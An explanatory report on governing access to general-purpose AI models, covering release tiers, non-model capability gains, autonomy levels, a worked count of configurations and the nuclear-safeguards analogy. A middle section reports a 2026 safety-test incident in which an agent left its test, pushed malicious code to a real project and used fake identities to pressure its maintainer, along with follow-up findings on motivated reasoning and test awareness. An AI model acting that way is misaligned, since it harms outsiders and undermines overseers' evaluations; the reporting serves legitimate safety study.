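# Governing access to general-purpose AI models: chokepoints, licensing and monitoring

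## How a general-purpose AI model is built, released and used

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from a very large and varied body of data and can do many different tasks, such as drafting text, writing software, translating and interpreting images. Older AI systems were instead mostly built for one task. A bank, for example, would train a model on past loan applications and their outcomes so that it could score new applications. Companies in the United States and China, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and far more firms build products on them.

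Governing access to these models means deciding who may use them, in what form and on what conditions. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks access down into the part of the model on offer (such as its answers or its code), what people may do with it, and who receives it, from a company's own staff to the general public. These choices come up at different stages between raw data and a finished task, and several companies usually share the work.

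### From data to weights

Developers first gather text, images and other material, largely from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private content. In pre-training, a language model then learns to predict tokens (words or fragments of words) that the training software has hidden. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, regard this method, called self-supervision, as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. The correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to decide in advance what the model is for.

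During training, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights whenever a prediction is wrong. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are the product of a training run, and anyone who obtains them can copy, run and alter the model.

Developers measure the computation used in this process in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Some laws and bills use the FLOP total to define which models they cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

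A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. In this stage, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs that human raters prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely during post-training. Engineers call the pre-trained model the base model, but in governance debates the term often means any trained model on which several products or versions are built.

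Wang and colleagues point out that other people can fine-tune an existing model without knowing how its developer built it, and that the developer need not know what the fine-tuning is for. Very few companies can afford to build the original model, but fine-tuning it is much cheaper, and many people can do it. Those who hold the model's weights can use fine-tuning to undo its refusals.

### From weights to a finished task

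To use a trained model, somebody must load its weights onto chips and run it. Running the model to get an output from an input is called inference, and the company that provides inference is the host, which may be the developer or a cloud company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered it both ways. Customers could use it through Amazon Bedrock, a service that keeps their data inside Amazon's infrastructure, or through a second platform that Anthropic operates.

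Many deployers, the businesses that build a model into a product or service, use the model without having access to its weights. They use an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another and receives the results. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it returns. At those rates, a job that takes in 200,000 tokens of documents and returns 20,000 tokens of analysis costs $3. Few firms would train their own model when they can use an existing one at those prices.

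The deployer builds a system around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. An agent is a system that uses such tools to pursue a goal with little or no human supervision. The user may give it only a sentence of instructions. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had Fable 5 carry out a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe estimated that the job would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

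Safeguards form another layer between the user and the weights, and a prompting method that gets past them is called a jailbreak. One safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks the risky ones. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like part of an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. Anthropic can retune the classifiers without retraining the main model.

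Wang and colleagues list the participants in this process as suppliers of data, suppliers of computing power, model developers, hosts, adapters who fine-tune models for particular purposes, and application builders. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, develops chips as well as models.

### Ways of giving access

A developer with a finished model has to decide how much access to give other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges the options on a scale from fully closed models, which outsiders cannot use at all, to fully open ones, whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Irene Solaiman with the idea of release as a gradient, and Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for the middle of it. Under structured access, people use a model through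 an interface that lets the developer enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission. The table adds release to selected partners, which Anthropic used for its strongest models in 2026.

| Way of giving access | What the developer can see | What the developer can change | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, if it keeps records | Weights, safeguards and tools | Everything |
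| Selected partners | Who the partners are, and their traffic as far as contracts allow | The model and its safeguards, partner by partner | Any partner's access |
| Public application, such as a chatbot | Accounts and conversations | The model, safeguards and interface, for everyone at once | Any account, or the whole product |
| Public API | Requests and answers, but little of the product around them | The model and its safeguards, but not the deployer's scaffold | Any customer's access, or the model itself |
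| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus the examples customers train on | The same, though customers now shape the model's behaviour too | The same, plus the customised versions |
| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing once copies run elsewhere | Only later versions, which nobody has to adopt | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Even companies with closed models have a narrow view of what happens downstream, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing-based groups Concordia AI and Z.AI produced together. A company can see the requests sent to its model but much less of how people use the answers. For example, a request to find the weak points in a piece of software reads much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from an attacker.

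How much a developer sees also depends on contracts. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Its reason is that some attacks are spread across many requests and do not show up in any single one. When the successor, Fable 5.1, arrived in September, AWS (2026) told its customers that extra rules on data retention, safety review and access would apply to the model wherever they bought it. In the same notice, AWS promised an arrangement, built with Anthropic, that would let eligible customers use such models and keep their data in a cloud environment they control.

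A company that hosts a model can withdraw access from every customer at once. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and to a related, restricted model, Mythos 5, and later restored both. A suspension can stop the products of customers who have done nothing wrong from working, which gives some buyers a reason to prefer weights they can download and run themselves.

A single scale can mislead because one model can occupy two places on it at once. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On the same day, Anthropic offered it to the public as Fable 5, with the full set of classifiers, and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Positions on the scale also change quickly. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought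 no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organisations use one.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once they are public. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a file, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other machines. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones.

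Publishing a model's weights does not remove every practical barrier to using it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which includes the equipment and skill needed to use it. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommended running them on at least 64 linked AI chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a small hospital may be unable to use a model it can download. The barrier is lower for a well-funded criminal group or a foreign ministry.

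A model's abilities can also spread even if its developer doesn't release it. Thieves could copy the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case up to December 2025. A rival can also collect a model's answers through the API and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The original developer keeps its weights and can still cut off the rival's API access, but it has no control over the imitation.

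### Where the four kinds of control act

Chokepoint controls act at the start of the chain, mostly before any weights exist. A chokepoint is a scarce, visible step that every route to a technology must pass through, so whoever controls it controls the rest. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. The United Nations panel names three stages of the supply chain at which one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in making the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA in designing chips for AI. Governments can restrict who buys such chips or ask cloud companies to report large training runs. Inference needs chips too, so governments keep some of this leverage after training, but much less, because running a model takes far less equipment than creating one.

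Product certification comes near the end of the process, when a manufacturer has finished a product and wants to sell it. Aircraft and car regulators work this way. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the finished product is the deployer's system with a stated purpose. A regulator could also try to certify the model on its own, and the choice between the two matters a lot.

The host applies access rules and monitoring because it has the accounts, logs and classifiers, and can refuse a request or close an account. These controls work only while a company keeps the model's weights to itself.

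A government may require a licence to train a model, to release it or to deploy it for a particular purpose. Enforcing any of these licences depends on other controls. A regulator that revokes a deployment licence needs a host that can switch the service off, and a training licence is hard to enforce if the authorities cannot tell who has the chips.

### The model and its use

All four face the same difficulty. The model is the easiest thing in the chain for a regulator to identify because it has a name, a developer and a release date, and there are few leading models. But its benefits and harms depend on how it is used, which a regulator cannot predict by examining the model alone.

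Wang and colleagues compare general-purpose models with task-specific AI. Systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all make decisions about people, so they raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model might write children's stories with unsuitable material, draft legal documents with invented citations or leaked confidences, or produce code with security holes. These uses share the model's technical make-up, its size and the computation behind it. Regulators can measure these features, but the measurements are poor guides to any of the harms. Rules based on them are therefore, in the paper's words, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

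In medicine, the same general-purpose AI model may edit a doctor's notes and tell a frightened person what a lump means. The United Nations panel notes that general-purpose AI saves time on clinical paperwork and that about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. A test before release could show that a model handles paperwork well enough without establishing much about how well it answers health questions.

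A preference for regulating uses does not rule out regulating models. Wang and colleagues prefer rules on uses, but they accept rules based on a model's technical properties if use-based rules are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They also hold developers responsible, who are few, powerful and in control of the core components. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that model-level rules are becoming less effective as deployers get more ability out of the same model with better scaffolds or more computing time. They still want to keep existing controls and add others elsewhere, partly because it is hard to identify the firms that matter among the many companies building systems.

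The two positions are closer than they appear, and their remaining disagreement is about information. A developer that hosts its own model can change it or switch it off but often does not know what a customer is using it for, while the customer knows the purpose but can rarely inspect the weights. Rules that cover only one of them will miss something the other knows or controls, so a regulator has to connect the two through contracts, reporting duties or conditions on access. If the weights can be downloaded, even that may be impossible. In the worst case, a single group can hold the model, the scaffold and the plan for using them, and the regulator may never learn that the group exists.

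## Why one model produces systems with different abilities and risks

A bank can check its loan-scoring model fairly easily by setting aside some past loans before training, having the trained model score them, and comparing the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. This test closely resembles the model's later use because the model will only ever process loan applications.

Wang and colleagues describe three properties that make a test of a single-purpose model useful to a regulator. The test has an obvious target, because the developer trained the model for a stated purpose. It has a definite scope, because evaluators know what inputs the model will receive. Other evaluators can reproduce it with the same data and measures. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test, so evaluators rely instead on benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, often in the form of multiple-choice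 questions. The scores are often a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job.

Rules therefore work differently for the two kinds of AI. A rule about a loan-scoring model is in effect a rule about lending, since anyone who wants to screen tenants will usually build another model. A rule about a general-purpose model has to cover all its uses. Wang and colleagues find that legislators have already confused the two kinds. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, covers systems that generate content but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, a requirement that suits credit scores but makes little sense for generated content such as poems. Conversely, a New York bill, A6453-B, defines AI by its predictions, recommendations and decisions, although its provisions on the theft of model weights clearly concern generative systems.

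Much of what a finished system can do comes from outside the model, so the model's abilities are not fixed at release. If they were, a regulator could tolerate an unclear purpose, because it could measure the abilities once and consider particular uses later.

### Ability from outside the base model

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. They divide these into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

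Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. A model can reason at greater length, or it can make many attempts and keep the best one. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of ten and a program can check each solution. If p is the success rate of a single attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and twenty attempts, the chance is about 88%. Twenty attempts use the same weights and cost up to twenty times as much as one, but a tester who allowed only one attempt would have recorded a 10% success rate.

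Practical methods are more elaborate. In recursive self-aggregation, for example, a model repeatedly merges its own draft answers into better ones. Goemans and colleagues report that this let a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 likewise beat Gemini 3, the stronger model overall, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone can download the Qwen and DeepSeek models, and controls on closed models are less effective if people can get similar results by running a downloaded model for longer. These 2025 results rest on benchmarks, however, so they are better evidence about well-defined problems than about messy ones.

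Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that the trade could be much larger. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses repeated sampling or longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a legal threshold that counts only training computation could miss a capable system. Ansari also describes a route that Goemans and colleagues do not treat separately, in which developers compress abilities that once needed a data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware.

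Systems gain abilities from tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but somebody other than the base model's developer can do it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. With these tools, a model can read through a program's code, run the suspect part and use the result to decide where to look next, whereas without tools it can only suggest where the program might be faulty. In 2024 Big Sleep became the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers do not know about.

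Google built both the model and the system in that case, but several outside groups have also built agents that look for flaws automatically. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for espionage. Developing such a scaffold takes skill and computing time but far less money than a training run, and anyone can copy the method once it is public. Goemans and colleagues do not think every product deserves this kind of attention, because most add a search tool or set of prompts already in wide use, which barely changes the model's risks.

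Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers lack. A government, for example, might have a list of undisclosed software flaws, data on dangerous pathogens, or expertise in nuclear physics. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have. That research did not use classified data, so it is only a rough indication of what secret assets could do. Few organisations hold such assets, which limits the problem but also leaves outside testers almost unable to estimate its size.

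### How governance of the model can fail

A developer who tests a model before release has to bring out its abilities and then contain the dangerous ones. Goemans and colleagues define three ways this can go wrong.

Elicitation failure happens when the developer cannot bring out abilities that other people will later find. The tester who allowed only one attempt at the programming problem is a small example. Mitigation failure happens when the developer finds a dangerous ability but cannot contain it. A jailbreak may get past the safeguards, or the dangerous ability may be one that honest customers are paying for, such as finding flaws in software.

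Overhang cost is the expected harm when testers miss an ability, and it tends to grow as models get stronger. This growth can cancel out progress in testing. If testers halve their chance of missing a dangerous ability, from 10% to 5%, but the harm it could cause triples, expected harm still rises by half.

Some developers have responded by measuring what a person or group with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of the most it could ever do, which nobody can establish. A test might assume three skilled people with a month and $10,000 of computing. This makes the test finite, but the developer has to guess correctly who will use the model and how much they will spend. The problem will get worse if future models keep learning after release, because the weights in use will no longer be the ones anybody tested.

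### Autonomy as a design choice

Two systems with the same model and tools can still differ in how much they do before a person steps in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without its user. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates them all with one example, a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level.

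| Level and person's role | What the agent does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and takes over any task at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and carries out the study, and asks about priorities and sources | Gives feedback, pauses the work and requests changes |
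| 4. Approver | Chooses the data and methods, and stops only for passwords, obstacles or a final sign-off | Approves or rejects what the agent proposes |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report and works around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The model is equally capable in every row. A very capable agent that has to check with its user before each action has low autonomy, whereas a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the range of actions that an agent's tools allow. The simple agent in this example has almost no agency. A regulator could therefore restrict either property without restricting the other.

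*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five autonomy levels to grade companies' in-house agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. Measuring autonomy is harder. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of it still rely on capability benchmarks, which measure whether an agent completes a task, not how often it turns to a person. Feng and colleagues propose letting the agent work alone first, then adding human help in stages until it succeeds often enough. This method still partly measures ability, because a weak agent would need a lot of help and so receive a low autonomy level, even if its designers never meant it to ask for help.

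An agent's level of autonomy in practice can also differ from its level on paper. Some companies' safety frameworks treat an agent that can earn money by itself as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn the same money is about as risky if the user always clicks. People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, which in effect makes them observers rather than approvers.

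### One model, 240 configurations

These choices multiply quickly. Suppose a company builds products on one model and can switch four tools on or off: web browsing, code execution, email and payments. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets of tools. The company also chooses one of the five autonomy levels and one of three kinds of data access: only what the user types, the company's internal files, or restricted records such as patients' medical histories. It can therefore configure the same weights in 16 × 5 × 3 = 240 ways.

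A plausible pre-release test would cover three of them, just over 1% of the total. The developer might test the model as a chatbot without tools, as an unsupervised agent that can run code, and as the same agent with web access. All three would use only what the testers typed in, and none could send an email or spend money.

The figure of 240 somewhat overstates the testers' work, because many configurations barely differ and 15 of them have no tools. Testers who want only an upper limit on dangerous abilities could also test just the system with every tool, the most data and no supervision, assuming that it can do whatever the others can. This shortcut is sensible but incomplete. The developer probably does not have the medical records or its customers' scaffolds, and an expert working alongside the agent at level 2 may achieve things that the agent cannot manage alone at level 5. The total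 also treats each tool as either on or off, although a good scaffold gets much more out of the same tools than a poor one. Adding three settings for computing time per answer would bring the total to 720.

Knowing the upper limit of a model's abilities also does little to help a regulator predict what will go wrong in ordinary products. An AI school tutor that has no tools, sees only what the pupil types and answers when asked is likely to give wrong explanations confidently and to do the pupil's homework too readily. A test for hacking ability has no bearing on either fault. The school would learn more by watching pupils of the right age use the tutor.

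A coding agent is closer to what developers test. It runs code, reads the web and works in a company's private files, and a programmer approves the important changes. It could introduce a security hole, delete something valuable, or follow hidden instructions on a web page and send private code to a stranger. The pre-release test would measure how well the model writes code, but the damage from a mistake depends on which files the company lets the agent access and how carefully the programmer reads the changes.

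The most capable system is not necessarily the riskiest. An agent that books travel needs web access, email and permission to make payments. Even if it isn't very capable, it can do harm by sending one payment to the wrong account. In 48 of the 240 configurations, the system can make payments and a person does no more than approve or watch. A spending limit or a day's delay before large transfers would reduce the danger in all 48 without changing the model. Switching to a weaker model might increase the danger, since it would probably make more mistakes.

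### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models under permissive conditions to find out how much they can do. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

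On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the investigation that followed, which found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had gone outside the test and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. The worst case involved Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5's underlying model that Anthropic reserves for selected partners. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down the runs within about an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

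The configuration clearly contributed. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached a real maintainer, whatever its weights. In some runs a mistake in the task prompt also made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. But the agent also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. It is also unclear how much the missing classifiers mattered, because AISI kept them off in its follow-up experiments.

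AISI stresses that these conditions differ from those in which the public uses such models. The difference is smaller for Anthropic's selected partners, who use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted.

The choice of model mattered too. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did so in their 44 runs.

AISI's researchers then replayed the worst case with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack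 would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after sixteen edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A direct prohibition made a large difference, while facts from which the agent could have drawn the same conclusion made no difference. Instructions are part of a system's configuration, so this result supports the view that configuration matters. It also suggests that approving a model based on its answers to questions is risky, because six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt somebody.

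Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5. Its written reasoning often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated, and the errors always favoured continuing the task. The researchers link this to training that rewards finishing tasks, but they don't have enough detail about Anthropic's training to be sure.

A test of eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios measured how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. One of those four, GPT-5.5, never attempted delivery, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm, so it might have gone further with better tools.

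The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to identify the scenario as a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of samples. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because its reasoning usually stated that the tool results were fabricated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to training.

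Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI about the set-up, including the open internet connection and the missing safeguards. But it attributes the incident only partly to the set-up, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company's first statement had focused more on testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely.

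Anthropic had meanwhile found four incidents of its own in tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic reported that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. An approval that depends on a particular configuration is only as reliable as the checks that the system has that configuration, and in these cases the specialists running the tests got it wrong.

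### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Some would object that this exaggerates the importance of the system, and that the model is still the best place to intervene. A scaffold cannot draw out an ability that the model lacks, and the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The formula for repeated attempts partly supports the objection. If a model's success rate on a task is zero, no number of attempts will help. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 2%, and reaching an even chance takes nearly 700 attempts. A better base model can succeed at the same task within a few attempts.

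Other evidence also indicates that training strongly affects what the rest of the system can achieve. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attacks ranged from zero to 60% across models, even though all had a similar set-up. Inference gain also depends heavily on training, because models improved little with extra computing time until developers began to use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason. Goemans and colleagues observe that complex scaffolds can yield more when the model inside them is better. Ansari's claim that training computation no longer determines ability at the frontier is therefore right only if "determines" means "fixes on its own".

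Goemans and colleagues accept that the most capable systems may continue to need the most capable models, but they argue that the minimum capability is rising too. As cheap models, public scaffolds and computing time improve together, more people can build systems that reach a given level of danger, even if the highest level stays out of their reach. They therefore expect each further effort at the model level to achieve less than earlier ones did.

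How much it helps to restrict the newest models depends on the harm. Running a convincing fraud takes a roughly fixed amount of ability, and once a cheap model with a good scaffold has it, restrictions on newer models will not take it away. The ability needed to break into a well-defended network keeps rising, because defenders can use the best models too, so an attacker with last year's model may keep falling behind. Restrictions on the newest models are therefore more useful against that attacker than against the fraudster.

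## What nuclear safeguards control, and whether AI has an equivalent

Nuclear weapons depend on a scarce material that inspectors can find, weigh and lock up, so many proposals for governing AI start from the nuclear example. Restricting the most capable AI models would be easier if building one also required such a material.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in large numbers of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it from the highly radioactive spent fuel. Both routes require large industrial plants, which few countries have.

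The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its authority comes largely from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the treaty as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that want this technology must accept the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards.

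Safeguards begin with a declaration. A government tells the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. It later supplies the plant's layout, the amount and form of the nuclear material, and the material's route through the building. Inspectors compare this information with the actual plant and choose where to take measurements.

The plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships out 750 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If a physical count finds 246 kg, then 4 kg is "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have taken it, or the scales may be slightly wrong. An error of just 1% in measuring the 800 kg would come to 8 kg, so at a plant that handles a lot of material, accounting alone cannot show whether any was taken.

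Between inspections, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens in sensitive areas. During a visit, inspectors count items, measure some of them and take samples. Counting is not enough, because a government could replace real fuel with dummy fuel or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Dust samples can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work.

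Export controls cover countries that do not yet have such plants. A group of supplier governments restricts sales of centrifuges, their parts and other specialised equipment. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in an online AI policy magazine, calls the whole regime "essentially an export cartel". Its members let some countries have material for energy and deny it to those that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere.

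### What 8 kg of plutonium means to an inspector

Inspectors need to know what amount of missing material would matter. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of metal enriched to 90%. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 1.5 tonnes of uranium at 5% enrichment. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction.

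At each plant, inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity of nuclear material over the accounting period, even 1 kg at a time, and that the plant has not secretly produced or separated weapons-usable material. They also want to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity soon enough for other governments to respond.

How quickly the IAEA must detect a diversion depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. It would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the country has already built the necessary facilities and tested the rest of the weapon. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed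 for detection should roughly match these conversion times, though it can be longer in a country where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared activity.

Even if both goals were met at every declared plant, a country could still have a secret one. Since the 1990s, the IAEA has therefore put more effort into checking that declarations are complete as well as correct. An additional protocol, adopted in 1997, gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying countries can avoid the most intrusive inspections this way.

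The IAEA's record is mixed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovering undeclared nuclear work in Iran in the early 2000s. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Inspectors can report what they find, but they rely on other governments to act on it.

### Reactor licensing

Safeguards and the licensing of power reactors have different purposes, though they are often confused. National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), license reactors to prevent accidents. To run a reactor, a company must show that the design, the site and the staff are safe enough, and the regulator keeps inspecting the plant for as long as it operates. The IAEA's inspectors check whether the government is diverting nuclear material. A reactor can pass one check and fail the other,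 as it would if a government secretly took plutonium from a plant that has never had an accident.

A "nuclear regulator for AI" and an "IAEA for AI" are therefore different proposals. The first would make developers prove that their systems are safe, and the second would check whether governments or companies are keeping an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that researchers who draw on domestic nuclear regulation are fairly optimistic. They borrow, for example, the principle that an operator must show that risks stay below a preset limit, and legal regimes that make operators liable for accidents and require them to carry insurance. But a nuclear regulator knows what a safe reactor has to do because a reactor has one purpose and stays in one place, which isn't true of a general-purpose model.

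### Six conditions for a chokepoint

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a weapon, meets six conditions. It is scarce, the plants that make it are hard to hide, and a bomb-maker has no substitute for it. Nobody can copy it quickly, since each further kilogram takes as much work as the last. Few organisations produce it, and governments own or closely control most of them. Finally, the line between peaceful and military use is fairly clear. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries in which the partner receives reactor fuel but agrees not to enrich uranium itself.

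The line between civilian and military enrichment is blurred, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% for a power station can also enrich it to 90% for a bomb. This is why governments have argued for decades over Iran's enrichment plants. Inspectors can still measure the level of enrichment, though, and a high level requires an explanation.

AI development has four main ingredients or products that a government might try to control in the same way.

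| Condition | Advanced chips | Model weights | Algorithms | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes, at the leading edge | Only until somebody publishes or steals them | Mostly not, since researchers publish many of them | Yes, for the most advanced work |
| Visible | Large data centres are, small groups of chips are not | No | No | Partly, through employers and publications |
| No substitute | Partly: older chips or better methods can do some of the work | No: another model may do as well | No: several methods often work | Partly: companies can train new people |
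| Slow to copy | Yes, a chip factory takes years to build | No, copying a file is quick | No, a clear description may be enough | Yes, expertise takes years |
| Few actors | Few makers, many buyers | Few developers at the frontier, many holders of open weights | Many | A few companies employ many of the best, but people change jobs |
| Clear peaceful–military line | No | No | No | No |

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to what nuclear safeguards control. They fully meet the condition on copying and partly meet most of the others. Skilled staff also score well, but applying safeguards to them would require a government to restrict where they live and work. AI Frontiers points out that having more physicists makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

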